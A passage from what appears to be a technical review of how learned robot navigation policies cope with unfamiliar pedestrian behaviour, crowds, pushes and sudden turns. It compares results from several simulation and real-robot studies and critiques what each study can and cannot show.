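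Yao and colleagues also tested two simpler versions of their policy. Without uncertainty estimates or the training limit, the same network fell from 92.7% under training conditions to 74.2% among rushing people and 71.1% among groups. With the estimates as an extra input but no limit, it reached 77.0% among rushing people and 83.1% among groups. The 2.8-point gain among rushing people is smaller than the variation between training runs, so the estimates helped little there until training also penalised the network for ignoring them.

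### The same training, different policies

CrowdNav++'s success rate among groups has a standard deviation of 15.2 points across only three trainings. Yao and colleagues don't list the individual success rates, but two policies at about 91% and one at about 64% would produce the reported figures. Under training conditions, the standard deviation across the three policies was 0.6 points. Researchers therefore couldn't have used the standard test to tell which policies would do badly among groups, and a researcher who trained only one could have concluded either that the method was robust or that it was fragile.

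The likely reason is that training barely constrained how the policies act near a tight group. ORCA walkers don't stay together, so several different responses to two people side by side would have earned nearly the same reward. Random differences in training then determined which response each policy learned. This is a guess, and testing it would require comparing the three policies' actions in the same group scenes. Yao and colleagues write that their own method varied least between seeds among groups, but in their table SafeCrowdNav varied less.

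### When social-force people are easier, and when they are harder

Replacing ORCA walkers with social-force walkers improved the performance of every learned policy in the table, but ORCA and MPC improved far more. The new crowd was easier, with gentler turns and wider gaps, so the learned policies hadn't generalised in any demanding sense.

Gong, Yao and colleagues later found the opposite in *Navigating the Proximity-Safety Balance* (2026). They trained a robot to follow one person through a crowd, using a version of CrowdNav they had extended with walls and obstacles. The enclosed spaces were up to 20 m on each side, with 40 people. The robot fails if it hits a person or an obstacle, or falls more than 5 m behind the person it is following. They ran 1,250 test episodes per condition. Each entry below gives the rate among ORCA walkers, then the rate among social-force walkers.

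| Method | Success | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Lost the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA follower | 17.7 → 22.2% | 27.8 → 14.4% | 37.0 → 54.4% | 17.4 → 9.0% |
| MPC follower | 31.0 → 29.6% | 30.1 → 31.2% | 12.6 → 14.7% | 26.3 → 24.5% |
| HEIGHT, an earlier learned policy | 52.3 → 35.8% | 21.4 → 22.9% | 13.3 → 27.5% | 13.0 → 13.8% |
| Policy of Gong and colleagues, ordinary training | 68.0 → 57.0% | 15.8 → 21.3% | 8.3 → 19.7% | 7.9 → 2.1% |
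| Policy of Gong and colleagues, full method | 78.1 → 64.3% | 10.7 → 20.1% | 5.4 → 13.6% | 5.8 → 2.0% |

Obstacles account for much of the difference between the two studies. HEIGHT's collision rate rose 15.7 points among social-force walkers, and collisions with obstacles made up 14.2 of those points. For the full method, obstacles made up nearly half of the increase. Yao and colleagues used an open room where the robot could hit only people, so this part of the increase could not have occurred there.

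Among social-force walkers, the ORCA follower hit people half as often, consistent with an ORCA robot's improvement in the open room, but it hit obstacles far more often. Part of that increase may occur because each episode has only one outcome, so a robot that no longer hits a person early on has more time to hit a wall. This can't explain the results for the learned policies, which hit both people and obstacles more often.

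Performance also depends on the robot's task. A robot heading for a fixed goal can take a wide detour or leave the crowd altogether, while a robot following a person has to stay close. The learned followers trained by Gong and colleagues lost their person less often among social-force walkers, so keeping up wasn't the problem. They may have kept up by driving through places that a robot free to choose its route would have avoided.

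The crowds may also have differed, although both studies call them social-force crowds. In Yao and colleagues' plots, social-force walkers keep further apart than ORCA walkers. Gong and colleagues report that social-force walkers change speed more markedly and, in dense scenes, move closer together and form cohesive clusters. The two papers share authors and build on the same simulator, so the walls, the density or the strength of the forces may explain the difference. Running the following task without obstacles would show how much of the loss depends on them.

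A new condition can also be easier overall but harder in one respect. Gong and colleagues tested a corridor 4.5 m wide with people walking both ways, and every method succeeded more often there than under training conditions. The full method's success rate rose from 78.1% to 89.8%. With several methods, the robot hit people more often, but it hit fewer obstacles and was less likely to lose the person it was following.

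Faster people reduced performance in both studies. When 15% of people walked at 1.4 to 1.7 m/s, the success rate of the full following method fell from 78.1% to 70.6%. The MPC follower's fell from 31.0% to 15.8%, the largest drop of any method in that test, as in the open room. Success also fell for all the learned followers when people walked in groups, but that test also changed the layout to an open space without obstacles. The full method hit people in 32.6% of those episodes, about three times as often as in training.

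### Whether people give way

Yao and colleagues trained one set of policies among people who avoid the robot and another among people who ignore it, then tested both sets in both crowds. In this test, which they report in an appendix, their own method had the largest performance drop they measured.

| | Tested among people who avoid the robot | Tested among people who ignore it |
|---|---|---|
| Trained among people who avoid the robot | 99.1% | 50.5% |
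| Trained among people who ignore it | 99.9% | 96.9% |

Policies that had relied on people giving way collided in almost half of all episodes when people stopped doing so. The loss was 49 points, compared with 10 for the same method among rushing people. Policies trained among people who ignored the robot showed no loss when tested among considerate people, and did at least as well as policies trained in that setting.

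The uncertainty estimates didn't prevent this, probably because they measure how far a person's movement differs from the prediction. A person who walks straight ahead without looking up is easy to predict, so the estimates can stay small while the robot waits for her to step aside. Yao and colleagues give the example of pedestrians looking at their phones, and they recommend training robots among people who don't react. Phone use makes this one of the most likely shifts a robot will meet.

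This asymmetry helps explain an apparently reassuring result from Van Der Meer and colleagues. They trained 27 policies, one for each combination of three learning methods, three pedestrian models and three arrangements of people. The pedestrian models were ORCA, the social force model, and a "headed" version of the social force model in which people have a facing direction and rarely walk sideways. They tested each policy in six crowds at five sizes, from 5 to 25 people, for a total of 81,000 episodes. Policies trained with SARL succeeded almost every time, regardless of which pedestrian model was used in the test.

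In that study, the training crowd affected the results more than the test crowd did. SARL policies trained among headed walkers took shorter paths, while those trained among social-force walkers kept more distance from people and accelerated more gently. Policies trained among ORCA walkers were the least comfortable to be near, especially in dense crowds. But people ignored the robot in training and avoided it in the tests, and a change in that direction was harmless in the table above. The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that the choice of pedestrian model has little effect on success when people give way.

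Van Der Meer and colleagues also ran cross-tests, dividing each policy's result in an unfamiliar crowd by its result in its own training crowd. Policies trained on either force model kept more distance and accelerated less when they moved to ORCA walkers, while a policy trained on ORCA accelerated more when it moved to force-model walkers. They conclude that training on force models generalises better. The ratios can't establish this on their own, because each one compares two different crowds. If ORCA walkers are easier to move among, any policy will do better with them. The comparison that tested all policies on the same set of crowds is better evidence, and the ORCA-trained policies did score worst on comfort in it.

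Van Der Meer and colleagues checked which crowds are easier by testing three simple planners, including an ORCA robot and a robot that drives straight for its goal and stops when somebody is within 20 cm. These planners did worst in social-force crowds and best in ORCA crowds. Yao and colleagues found the reverse order for their ORCA robot. A plausible reason is that the simulated people avoided the robot in Van Der Meer's tests but ignored it in Yao's.

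Cooperation isn't the whole explanation, though. Matsumoto, Tomita and colleagues (2025), in *COLSON*, tested an ORCA robot among five people crossing a circle.

| Five people | ORCA walkers | Social-force walkers |
|---|---|---|
| Who avoid the robot | 100.0% | 90.8% |
| Who ignore it | 42.8% | 19.0% |

Here social-force walkers were harder even when nobody reacted to the robot. A circle brings everyone to the centre at about the same time, while the random goals that Yao and colleagues used spread people out, which may be enough to reverse the order of difficulty again. Of the nine learned methods in the same comparison, some did better with social-force walkers and others worse. For example, among people who ignored the robot, AWAC rose from 29.8% to 42.7%, while DIPO fell from 30.3% to 6.9%. The strongest methods stayed above 96% in all four crowds, but a crowd of five people is an easy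 test.

The ORCA robot's score fell by 9 points when a different model moved the pedestrians and they still avoided the robot, but by 57 when ORCA pedestrians ignored it. A network trained by behavioural cloning fell from 77.3% to 5.1% when ORCA pedestrians ignored it. Whether pedestrians avoid the robot can therefore matter more than which model moves them, and a study that reports only the model omits this setting.

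### Several changes at once

Real crowds change in several ways at once. Park, Racca and colleagues (2026) simulated such a crowd in homes and offices reconstructed from scans of real buildings, in *Advantage-Driven Explicit Memory for Social Navigation*. Their baseline robot uses a camera, a range scan and the recent positions of people in view. It reached its goal in 89.5% of episodes with no people present, 76.2% among the people it had trained with, and 54.0% in the wilder crowd. People ignored the robot in both crowds.

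In the wilder crowd, some people walked in groups and others stood still in the robot's way. More people walked very slowly or very fast, and accelerations varied more. The density was always one person per 5 m², the maximum in training. These conditions all changed together, so the 22-point loss can't be attributed to any one of them.

A rough estimate suggests that crowding alone could explain more than half of the 22-point drop. In training, the density varied evenly between zero and the maximum, so it averaged half the maximum. Going from an empty building to the average density lowered success by 13.3 points. If success keeps falling linearly, going from the average to the maximum would lower it by another 13.3 points, to 62.8%. The new behaviour would then account for about 9 of the 22 points. The linear decline is an assumption, and if success falls faster as spaces fill up, the new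 behaviour would account for even less. Testing familiar walkers at the higher density would show how much of the drop comes from crowding.

Many of the failures seem not to have been crashes. The success rate dropped by 22 points, but the average number of collisions fell slightly. Collisions with people rose from 2.67 to 3.32, while collisions with the surroundings fell from 5.35 to 4.26. People standing in a corridor could have blocked the robot without touching it, but Park and colleagues don't report how the failed episodes ended, so this is a hypothesis.

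### How the robots fail

In one episode that Yao and colleagues illustrate, a robot running CrowdNav++ headed straight for its goal, people gradually closed in around it, and a collision became almost unavoidable. With their own policy, the robot moved out of the crowd at the start of the same episode and arrived safely. In an example from Gong and colleagues, a robot running HEIGHT failed in much the same way when it took the direct route to the person it was following and people boxed it in. Both failures happened under training conditions, so being surrounded does not prove distribution shift, although faster people would close the gaps sooner.

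Late reaction is a more specific danger with fast people. Suppose a person heads straight for the robot at speed $u$ while the robot waits, then dodges directly sideways at its top speed $v$. Let $D$ be the distance between their centres when she sets off and $r$ the sum of their radii. To avoid contact, the robot can wait no longer than

$$t_{\max}=\frac{1}{u}\left(D-\frac{r\sqrt{u^2+v^2}}{v}\right).$$

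For a CrowdNav robot with $v=1$ m/s, $r=0.6$ m and a starting gap of 2 m between the two bodies (so $D=2.6$ m), this gives 1.75 s against someone walking at 1 m/s and 0.63 s against someone running at 2 m/s. The robot chooses an action every 0.25 s, so it can let seven time steps pass before dodging the walker but only two before dodging the runner. A policy could have learned to watch for a second before moving, with no penalty among slow walkers, and the same habit would cause a collision with a runner. The calculation assumes the robot has open space to dodge into, which it may not have in a crowd.

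When pedestrians move in groups, a robot may try to cut through a gap that won't widen. The intrusion figures are consistent with this failure, though they don't record whether a robot passed between members of a group or only brushed its edge. Among groups, SafeCrowdNav spent 26.8% of its time steps in space that a pedestrian was about to occupy, up from 14.1%, and the ORCA robot's share rose from 1.1% to 20.5%. The method of Yao and colleagues stayed at 3.6% but took longer routes, averaging 29.7 m compared with 24.3 m under training conditions. Gong and colleagues report that their policy is most likely to fail when groups move in close alignment, when people turn suddenly, and when crowds are dense and fast.

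Timeouts happen mainly when pedestrians give way to the robot. In tests by Van Der Meer and colleagues, every failure of a learned policy was a timeout, whereas in tests by Yao and colleagues, where people ignored the robot, almost every failure was a collision. If a robot stops, people who give way will avoid it until time runs out, but people who don't react will walk into it. Some of the timeouts came from excessive caution. SARL policies trained against a dense stream of oncoming people learned to keep well clear of everyone, and they sometimes ran out of time when they had to cross a circle of people.

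A change in the crowd can shift a robot's main failure from timeouts to collisions. A robot steered by the social force model mostly timed out under training conditions, but among groups of pedestrians it never timed out and collided in 97% of episodes. A designer who had tested it only under training conditions might have tried to make it less cautious.

### Robots among real people

There is much less evidence from real crowds. Yao and colleagues ran their policy on a small wheeled robot on an outdoor terrace, without further training, and describe runs in which the robot slowed down for a pedestrian, passed behind him and got through dense crowds. They give no success rate, and they call larger real-world trials "the most challenging OOD setting" that remains to be tested. In those trials, they plan to count how often a person has to intervene.

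Gong and colleagues' person-following robot completed 7 of 10 runs, a success rate with a 95% interval of about 35% to 93%. They attribute the failures to missed detections, wrong estimates of where fixed obstacles were, and the person walking faster than the robot could drive. They conclude that the policy itself remained robust. That may be right, but the distinction matters little to a person the robot failed to detect. The fast walker isn't clear evidence of distribution shift either. In the simulator, people could walk at up to 1.4 m/s and the robot could drive at only 1.2 m/s, so training could already include a person the robot couldn't keep up with.

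Incidents involving delivery robots on public pavements also need to be sorted by cause. Suppose a robot drives into the path of someone in a wheelchair and they collide. A bystander's video could show how both moved. To attribute the collision to distribution shift, an investigator would also need to know whether a learned policy was driving, rather than a conventional planner or a remote operator, whether the robot had detected the wheelchair, and whether the training data or simulator contained similar motion. The investigator could find the first two in the operator's logs, but would need access to the training set-up for the third.

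Even a well-documented incident can't show how often encounters end in a collision. Ten collisions with runners might mean that the policy handles runners badly, or that the robots work beside a popular running route. To compare how the policy handles familiar and unfamiliar motion in the field, operators would also have to count the uneventful encounters of each kind.

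## When the robot itself is pushed or turned

Someone who bumps into the robot, leans on it or spins it round causes uncommanded motion. This changes $F$, the robot's dynamics, even if everyone else in the room walks exactly as in training.

The main difficulty is that the policy's memory no longer matches the robot's position. Suppose a robot is following a woman who is 2 m straight ahead, and a passer-by turns the robot 50° to the left. A camera with a 90° field of view covers 45° to each side, so she is just outside the picture. If the policy still acts as though she were straight ahead, the robot heads for a point 1.7 m from her. A policy without memory does no better, because an image without her gives little indication of which side she is on.

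Sensors other than the camera can detect some of this motion. Wheel encoders, which count the turns of the wheels, don't detect a shove that makes the wheels skid or any movement while someone carries the robot. A gyroscope would register the 50° turn, but many camera-based policies don't receive its readings.

A steady pull, such as a child hanging on to the robot, displaces it in the same direction at every step, so the displacements accumulate. Random jostling in a packed lift lobby moves it in different directions, so much of the motion cancels out. Even a brief, sudden turn can take the person the robot is following out of view.

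Published tests mostly simulate generic disturbances, without modeling a person who pushes the robot. A push could cause the same motion, but so could a slope, a worn wheel, wind or a bump in the floor. The results apply to human pushes only to the extent that a real push resembles the simulated displacement.

### Early tests with drifting and damaged robots

Chattopadhyay, Hoffman and colleagues (2021), in *ROBUSTNAV*, trained robots in simulated apartments without people, then changed how the robots' bodies responded to commands. With a constant bias, forward steps or turns were too large or too small by a fixed amount throughout an episode. With a random bias, the error changed at every step. Drift made each forward step veer 10° to one side, moving the robot about 4 cm sideways for every 25 cm travelled. In the harshest test, the robot could turn in only one direction. The table gives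 success rates for camera-only robots on two tasks.

| Change to the robot | Reaching a coordinate | Finding an object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8% | 31.1% |
| Constant bias | 92.8% | 31.5% |
| Random bias | 94.7% | 30.9% |
| Drift | 95.7% | 29.7% |
| One turning direction fails | 20.6% | 4.2% |

Bias and drift did little harm. One explanation is that the robots heading for a coordinate had a GPS and compass sensor, which kept their policy up to date on their position and heading. That can't be the whole explanation, because the robots looking for an object had no such sensor and also lost little, though their success rate was lower to begin with. Another likely reason is that the goals didn't move, so a robot that strays from its path to a television can look for it again in the same place.

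The failed turning direction is more revealing because the policies seldom completed their tasks, even though many were probably still possible. The robot turns in steps of 30°, so eleven right turns leave it facing the same way as one left turn, and each episode allows 300 steps. A person holding one side of a robot could restrict it in a similar way.

Shah, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) reported more encouraging results on real robots in *GNM*. They trained one camera-based policy on more than 60 hours of driving by six different robots. When they then capped how fast the robot could turn, the policy took a longer, smoother path to its goal. It also reached its goals after they moved the camera and after they damaged the robot during a run. They give no success rates for these trials, so the results show that the policy can cope with such changes but not how often.

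The policy receives the current image and the five before it, a sequence that contains information about how the robot moves. In separate tests on an undamaged robot, adding the five earlier images raised average progress towards the goal in the hardest environments from 36% to 70%. This history suits a lasting change such as weak steering, but just after a shove, most of the images predate the shove.

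### Three person-following models knocked off course

Zlotnikov, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026), in *Knocked Off Course*, studied uncommanded motion in much more detail. They tested three vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take in images and text and output robot actions: Uni-NaVid (7 billion parameters), LightNav-0 (4 billion) and OmTrackVLA (0.6 billion). Each model had to follow a person, described in a short text, through simulated buildings using one camera with a 90° field of view. They ran 2,102 episodes of at most 300 steps each across three sets of buildings. To succeed, the robot generally had to end the episode with the person in view and within 3 m, without having come closer than 0.5 m.

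After each commanded step, the simulator moved the robot's body a little further, and the camera moved with it. There were five kinds of disturbance.

| Disturbance | What it does to the robot | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|
| Current | Pushes it in one fixed direction at every step | 9 cm per step |
| Gust | Pushes it in directions that change at random over a few steps and average out to zero | About 9 cm per step |
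| Veer | Turns it towards the same side whenever it drives | 4.3° per step |
| Instant target loss | Turns it once, so that the person is suddenly out of view | 65–85° in one step |
| Smooth target loss | Makes the same total turn at 20° per step | 65–85° over 4 or 5 steps |

The first three disturbances had four severities, equal to 16, 24, 32 and 48% of an ordinary Uni-NaVid step (18.7 cm forward or a 9° turn). The two target-loss disturbances had three severities, which left the person 10, 20 or 30° beyond the edge of the picture. These two occurred only while the robot was following the person and had them near the centre of its view. Zlotnikov and colleagues compared every disturbed run with an undisturbed run of the same episode.

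The next table gives each model's success rate without disturbance and the share of that rate it lost at the highest severity. The target-loss columns include only episodes in which the turn happened.

| Model | Undisturbed success | Current | Veer | Gust | Instant loss | Smooth loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uni-NaVid | 61.6% | 66% | 54% | 36% | 81% | 69% |
| LightNav-0 | 91.5% | 47% | 7% | 19% | 91% | 44% |
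| OmTrackVLA | 78.0% | 59% | 80% | 33% | 95% | 90% |

Testing only one type of disturbance would have given a misleading ranking of the models. Uni-NaVid lost the most success under current, but OmTrackVLA lost the most under veer. This may be partly because veer acts only when the robot drives, and OmTrackVLA drove on 96% of its steps, compared with 57% for Uni-NaVid. But how often the robot drove can't explain why LightNav-0 lost only 7% of its success under veer, since it drove on 80% of its steps, more than Uni-NaVid did.

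Current harmed every model more than gust did, although both displaced the robot by about the same amount per step. Over a typical episode at the highest severity, the displacements from current added up to 5–7 m, while those from gust added up to less than 2 m. This suggests that a person who keeps pulling a robot gently is a bigger problem than a crowd that keeps bumping it.

The instant turn damaged all three models the most, and doing well under other disturbances did not predict resistance to it. LightNav-0 was hardly affected by veer, but one sudden turn cut its success rate by 91%. Even at the mildest severity, with the person only 10° out of view, its success rate fell from above 90% to between 14% and 24%, depending on the set of buildings. Seeing the person leave the picture helped LightNav-0, whose success rate fell by only 44% when the same turn was spread over several steps.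 OmTrackVLA still lost 90% of its success with the smooth turn, after which it often turned back the right way but seldom found the person again.

The instant turn reduced Uni-NaVid's success rate by the smallest proportion, though Uni-NaVid also had the lowest success rate without the turn. The published figures imply that it still had the highest success rate in episodes where the turn took place, at about 13%, compared with 9% for LightNav-0 and 4% for OmTrackVLA. None of these rates would be acceptable for a robot that people might bump into.

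The simulator models a shove by assigning the robot a new position, which leaves out skidding wheels, toppling, and a person standing beside the robot and blocking its camera. Zlotnikov and colleagues compare their severity levels with the wheel slip of planetary rovers on sand and slopes, not with measurements of how far people push robots. They also point out that someone could easily cause the failure on purpose, because a single well-timed bump may be enough to make a robot lose the person it follows.

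### Why the models don't turn back

A model could fail to turn back because its images contain no usable sign of the turn, because the model discards that information, or because the information has no effect on its action. Zlotnikov and colleagues traced information about the motion through each model to find out which.

They began with probes, which are small networks trained to read one quantity from a larger network's internal activity. Here the quantity was the camera's movement between two consecutive images, and the probes trained only on undisturbed driving. Let $\hat m$ be the movement that a probe reads, $c$ the commanded movement and $u$ the uncommanded part. In a simplified form, the researchers fitted

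$$\hat m = \alpha c + b\,u + d.$$

If $b$ is 0, the reading contains only the commanded movement. If $b$ is 1, it contains the uncommanded movement in full.

The probe's results depended heavily on how it received the two images. One version received their features side by side. The other received a measure of how closely each patch of one image matched nearby patches of the other, which makes any shift between them explicit. In one set of buildings, $b$ for Uni-NaVid's forward motion under current was 0.23 with the first version and 0.55 with the second. The features therefore contained the information, mainly in the relation between the images. For LightNav-0, however, the two versions worked about equally well.

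Much of this information disappears when a model compresses past images. Uni-NaVid and OmTrackVLA keep the current image as an 8 by 8 grid of features but reduce each recent past image to 2 by 2, which saves computation. Reducing only the previous image in this way lowered the average $b$ for forward motion under current from 0.35 to 0.03 for Uni-NaVid, and from 0.41 to 0.06 for OmTrackVLA. LightNav-0 processes its two latest images together, so it never compresses the previous one. This may be why it withstood current and gust better, but it can also move sideways, which Uni-NaVid can't, and the researchers don't settle on a cause.

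Large turns can still be detected after the compression. Even with the previous image reduced to 2 by 2, matching it against the current one gave the correct direction in 78 to 85% of cases. The researchers then tested whether a probe could read the direction from the decision state, the internal state from which the model computes its next action. They used only turns that did not follow a turn command, since the command could have revealed the direction. At the most informative layer, the probe was right in 63 to 74% of cases for Uni-NaVid and 92 to 94% for LightNav-0. For OmTrackVLA, it was right in only 27 to 34% of cases, but its output still carries information, because reversing its answers would make it right about two-thirds of the time or more. These figures somewhat overstate how well the direction can be read, because the researchers chose the layer after seeing the results, and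 the readings were weaker at the final layer.

Knowing which way to turn back would have been enough to find the person again in most cases. After the mildest instant turn, the researchers used a simple script to turn the robot back, using the model's own range of actions. When the script had the true direction, the robots found the person within 20 steps in 89 to 98% of cases, compared with 53 to 60% when it chose a side at random. Without the script, the models found the person in 37 to 52% of cases, so none did better than choosing at random. For LightNav-0, giving the script the true direction raised success over whole episodes from 21 to 82%. A gyroscope could supply that direction on a real robot, but the study deliberately considered only what a model could do with its camera.

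The last step tested whether the direction in the decision state affects the action. For each turn, the researchers rendered the same scene again with the robot turned the other way, keeping all the earlier images identical. They then copied parts of the model's internal state from the mirrored run into the original one. Let $D_e$ be the change in the model's steering when it receives the mirrored image in event $e$, and $\Delta_e$ the change when it receives only the copied part. The share of the effect that the part carries is

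$$M=\frac{\sum_e \operatorname{sign}(D_e)\,\Delta_e}{\sum_e |D_e|}.$$

Copying the whole decision state transferred between 73 and 100% of the effect, while copying only the component the probe had read the direction from transferred less than 3%. The steering depended mostly on where the person appeared in the picture, which is a reasonable rule only while the person is in view.

This test changed only one linear direction within the decision state, so a model could still use information about the turn in a more scattered form. Even so, the test explains how a model can contain the right information and fail to turn back. Zlotnikov and colleagues mention a similar finding by others, in which a navigation model's internal activity encoded collisions that the model then did not avoid.

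### Fine-tuning on unexpected turns

Zlotnikov and colleagues next trained Uni-NaVid further on new data equal to 1.7% of its original training set. They trained the simplest version on undisturbed episodes and episodes with random turns. The second version also received the previous image at full 8 by 8 resolution. The third also had to state, before choosing an action, how the robot had moved and which side the person was on. The fourth added a penalty for making the same turn after left and right were swapped in those statements.

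All four versions recovered better than the original model from the same starting point. Success rose by 12 to 22 percentage points after a smooth turn and by 5 to 8 after an instant one, a small gain compared with the loss an instant turn causes. The fourth version did best after a smooth turn, where it closed 76% of the gap to undisturbed success. The simplest version gained 11.7 points after a smooth turn, so practice with turns accounts for roughly half of the fourth version's gain there. The fourth version's undisturbed success also rose by 7.8 points.

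The written statements influenced the steering. When the researchers swapped left and right in a model's own statements after an instant turn, its first turn reversed in 68 to 84% of cases. The component that the probe had read still had almost no effect on steering, so training had given the information another way to influence the action. This isn't dependable yet, because the models often got the side of an unseen person wrong.

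These gains are weak evidence of how a model handles motion missing from its training, because the new data included sudden turns. The gust results are better evidence, since the new data contained no gusts and success under gust still rose for all four versions. Under current, which was also absent, no version improved reliably. The experiment covered one model in simulation, with one training run per version. Repeated training runs of CrowdNav++ gave widely different results among groups of pedestrians, so retraining the four versions could change their order.

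### Robots that people pull on purpose

Some robots need to respond to a pull instead of correcting for it. A blind person may hold a guide robot by a handle or leash, and a tug can mean "go left". The robot also has to ignore the slight drag of the person walking behind it, and stay upright if that person stumbles.

DeFazio, Hirota and Zhang (2023), in *Seeing-Eye Quadruped Navigation with Force Responsive Locomotion Control*, trained a four-legged robot to handle pulls on its leash. Their policy works at a lower level than a navigation policy. It takes a velocity command and outputs joint angles that make the robot walk. In training, the simulator gave the robot a small backward jerk every 0.6 s, to imitate a person trailing on a taut leash, and a larger one in a random direction every 3 s, to imitate a deliberate tug. A second network learned to estimate the force of the larger tugs from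 the robot's joint sensors and its inertial sensor, which measures acceleration and rotation. The researchers left the small jerks out of this network's training so that it would not detect them.

They then tested the robot in a different simulator, with pushes of 25 to 100 newtons lasting up to half a second. It fell in 17.6% of 1,000 trials, compared with 59.9% with a conventional controller, and the pushes moved it about 40% less far off its path. A version trained without the force estimate fell in 19.0% of trials, so the estimate contributed little. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training with pushes, although the comparison with the conventional controller can't prove this. Even a 17.6% fall rate would be far too high for someone who depends on the robot.

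The force estimate matters more for navigation. The researchers marked points on a map where the person must choose the next goal by tugging left or right. Between these points, a conventional planner uses lidar to steer around obstacles. The researchers demonstrated the system by having the robot guide a blindfolded person through a corridor.

Later work makes the response to a pull more direct. *Proprioceptive Force Estimation for Quadruped Locomotion and Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses one force estimate both to help a four-legged robot keep walking and to generate its movement commands. The settings correspond to 0.05 m/s per newton, so a steady 10-newton pull would produce a command of about 0.5 m/s. The robot followed an elastic tether forwards and through a 180° turn, but only on flat ground. The researchers checked its force estimates against a reference only while it was standing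 still. *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog* (2026) varies the position of the person holding the robot during training. *Not an Obstacle for Dog, but a Hazard for Human* (2026) criticises guide-robot research for focusing mostly on the robot's own mobility and too little on how robot and person move together.

Another approach is to learn from recordings how people move when a robot guides them. In *Sample-Efficient Training of Robotic Guide Using Human Path Prediction Network*, Moon and Seo (2020) recorded 1,507 episodes in which 11 blindfolded volunteers held a handle on a wheeled robot, which measured how hard they pushed or pulled it. A network learned to predict how a person would move in response to the robot. It then generated more than 100,000 virtual episodes for training the robot's policy, which spared the volunteers the errors of early training. The trained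 robot guided eight participants accurately along its planned path. But the virtual people can only be as varied as the recordings. The volunteers were sighted, between 20 and 26 years old, and followed a robot that drove at less than 0.4 m/s and avoided drastic movements, so the recordings probably contained few or no stumbles or panicked yanks.

DeFazio and colleagues' system treats any sufficiently strong sideways pull as an instruction from the person it is guiding, because its force estimate doesn't identify who is pulling. If a stranger pulls or knocks the robot to the left just before a junction, it may take the left-hand corridor and lead its user the wrong way without losing its balance.

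## How much human motion a policy needs in training

Uni-NaVid recovered from sudden turns more often after training on them, and the policies that Yao and colleagues trained among people who ignored the robot did well in both of the study's crowds. Both results support training on the motion the robot will meet. But some robots have got past moving people after training only among stationary obstacles, so it is less clear how much human motion, or which kinds, a policy needs in training.

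### Training without moving people

*SPIN* (Uppal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) trained a policy for the Stretch, a wheeled robot with an arm and a depth camera on a motorised mount. The simulated training corridors contained only fixed obstacles. The researchers then tested the real robot in a laboratory and a study area, each with four fixed obstacles, and repeated the test with a person or object deliberately moving into its way. In both places, the robot reached its goal in 80% of runs with fixed obstacles and 60% with a moving one. The success rate of a conventional planner that used a premade map fell from 60% to zero in one place and from 40% to 20% in the other. In a separate demonstration, the robot turned aside when somebody kicked a box in front of it.

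These figures are rough, as they are all multiples of 20%, which is what five runs per condition would give. Contact doesn't end a run in this test either, and the robot's collisions rose from about 0.9 per run to 1.6 when something moved. Under CrowdNav's rule, some of its successes would probably have counted as failures.

Uppal and colleagues attribute the result to the policy's inputs, which give every position relative to the robot. Let $p$ be an obstacle's position relative to the robot, $v$ the robot's velocity and $w$ the obstacle's velocity. Then

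$$\frac{dp}{dt}=w-v.$$

In training, $w$ was always zero, but $p$ changed whenever the robot drove. A robot standing still while a person walks towards it at 0.5 m/s measures the same sequence of distances as a robot driving towards a box at 0.5 m/s. Much of what the robot observes near a slow walker may therefore have appeared in training.

Training covered many of the observations the robot gets as a person approaches, but not the transitions that follow its reactions. When the robot brakes, the gap to the box stops shrinking, but the person keeps walking toward it. Standing still was always safe in training, so the policy could do well without learning to get out of anyone's way.

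Frequent decisions partly compensate for a lack of human motion in training. The policy chooses a new command ten times a second, and a person walking at 1.34 m/s moves only 13 cm between commands, so even a policy that treats each view as a static scene acts on nearly current positions.

A wide margin also helps. In *N2M2*, Honerkamp, Welschehold and Valada (2023) trained robots in which a planner moves the gripper and a learned policy drives the base so that the arm can follow. Every obstacle in training stood still. In one simulated test, the robots had to carry a box from one table to another, first with fixed obstacles and then with three moving ones.

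| Robot | Fixed obstacles | Moving obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| PR2 | 97.6% | 81.6% |
| HSR | 92.0% | 88.0% |
| TIAGo | 91.6% | 50.4% |

Honerkamp and colleagues attribute the good results to the policy's tendency to keep some distance from obstacles when it can. It may have learned this because training added random noise to its actions, which makes close passes risky. But the obstacles moved at only 0.10 to 0.15 m/s, at most about a ninth of walking speed. At those speeds, a half-metre margin gives the robot at least 3.3 s before contact, enough for 33 decisions at ten per second. With a person approaching at 1.34 m/s, the same margin gives it 0.37 s, enough for three decisions.

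The margin didn't prevent the TIAGo from losing 41 points. This robot can't slide sideways, so it can't easily escape an obstacle that approaches its side. It would have to position itself early, but Honerkamp and colleagues point out that a policy trained without moving obstacles has no incentive to anticipate them.

The researchers also tested the PR2 and the HSR in real rooms while walking about and pushing wheeled objects around. Each robot succeeded in 12 of 15 runs. Among fixed obstacles, the PR2 succeeded in 12 of 15 and the HSR in 11. These runs are too few to rule out a substantial drop in success rate. The planner also recalculated the gripper's path as the scene changed, which helped the robots.

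Failing to anticipate people's motion causes the most trouble when someone crosses the robot's path. If a woman is walking from left to right and is still slightly left of the robot's line, a policy that treats her as a fixed obstacle will pass her on the right, which is where she is going. Wang and colleagues observed a related failure in MPPI, a conventional controller that marks people's current positions as blocked and ignores their velocity. It often held its course until a person was close, then reacted late. It succeeded in 8 of 20 real-world trials, while two learned policies that received people's velocities succeeded in 15 and 19.

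*120 Minutes and a Laptop* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from those of the CrowdNav++ and *Social NCE* papers) reports what looks like the strongest result without training on people. Its method, MINav, records images and commands while a robot wanders randomly around a room for an hour or two, then uses them to train a policy to reach the place shown in a photograph. After two hours of data collection in a furnished office, a four-legged robot reached its goals in 100% of trials, both in an empty office and with a pedestrian who kept walking into its path and staying in view. A wheeled robot succeeded in 92% of trials without the pedestrian and 88% with the pedestrian, whose presence increased its average time from 8 to 14 s.

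The test shows that a person in the image didn't stop the policy from finding its way. It is much weaker evidence that the policy avoids people, because a separate lidar system stopped the robot whenever something came too close in front, and the policy's reward was 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, with no penalty for contact. The researchers also used only five goals, all of which the robot already reached reliably. They don't state whether anyone walked past during data collection, and the image-processing network was pretrained on a large image collection that very likely included people.

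### Mixed and varied simulated crowds

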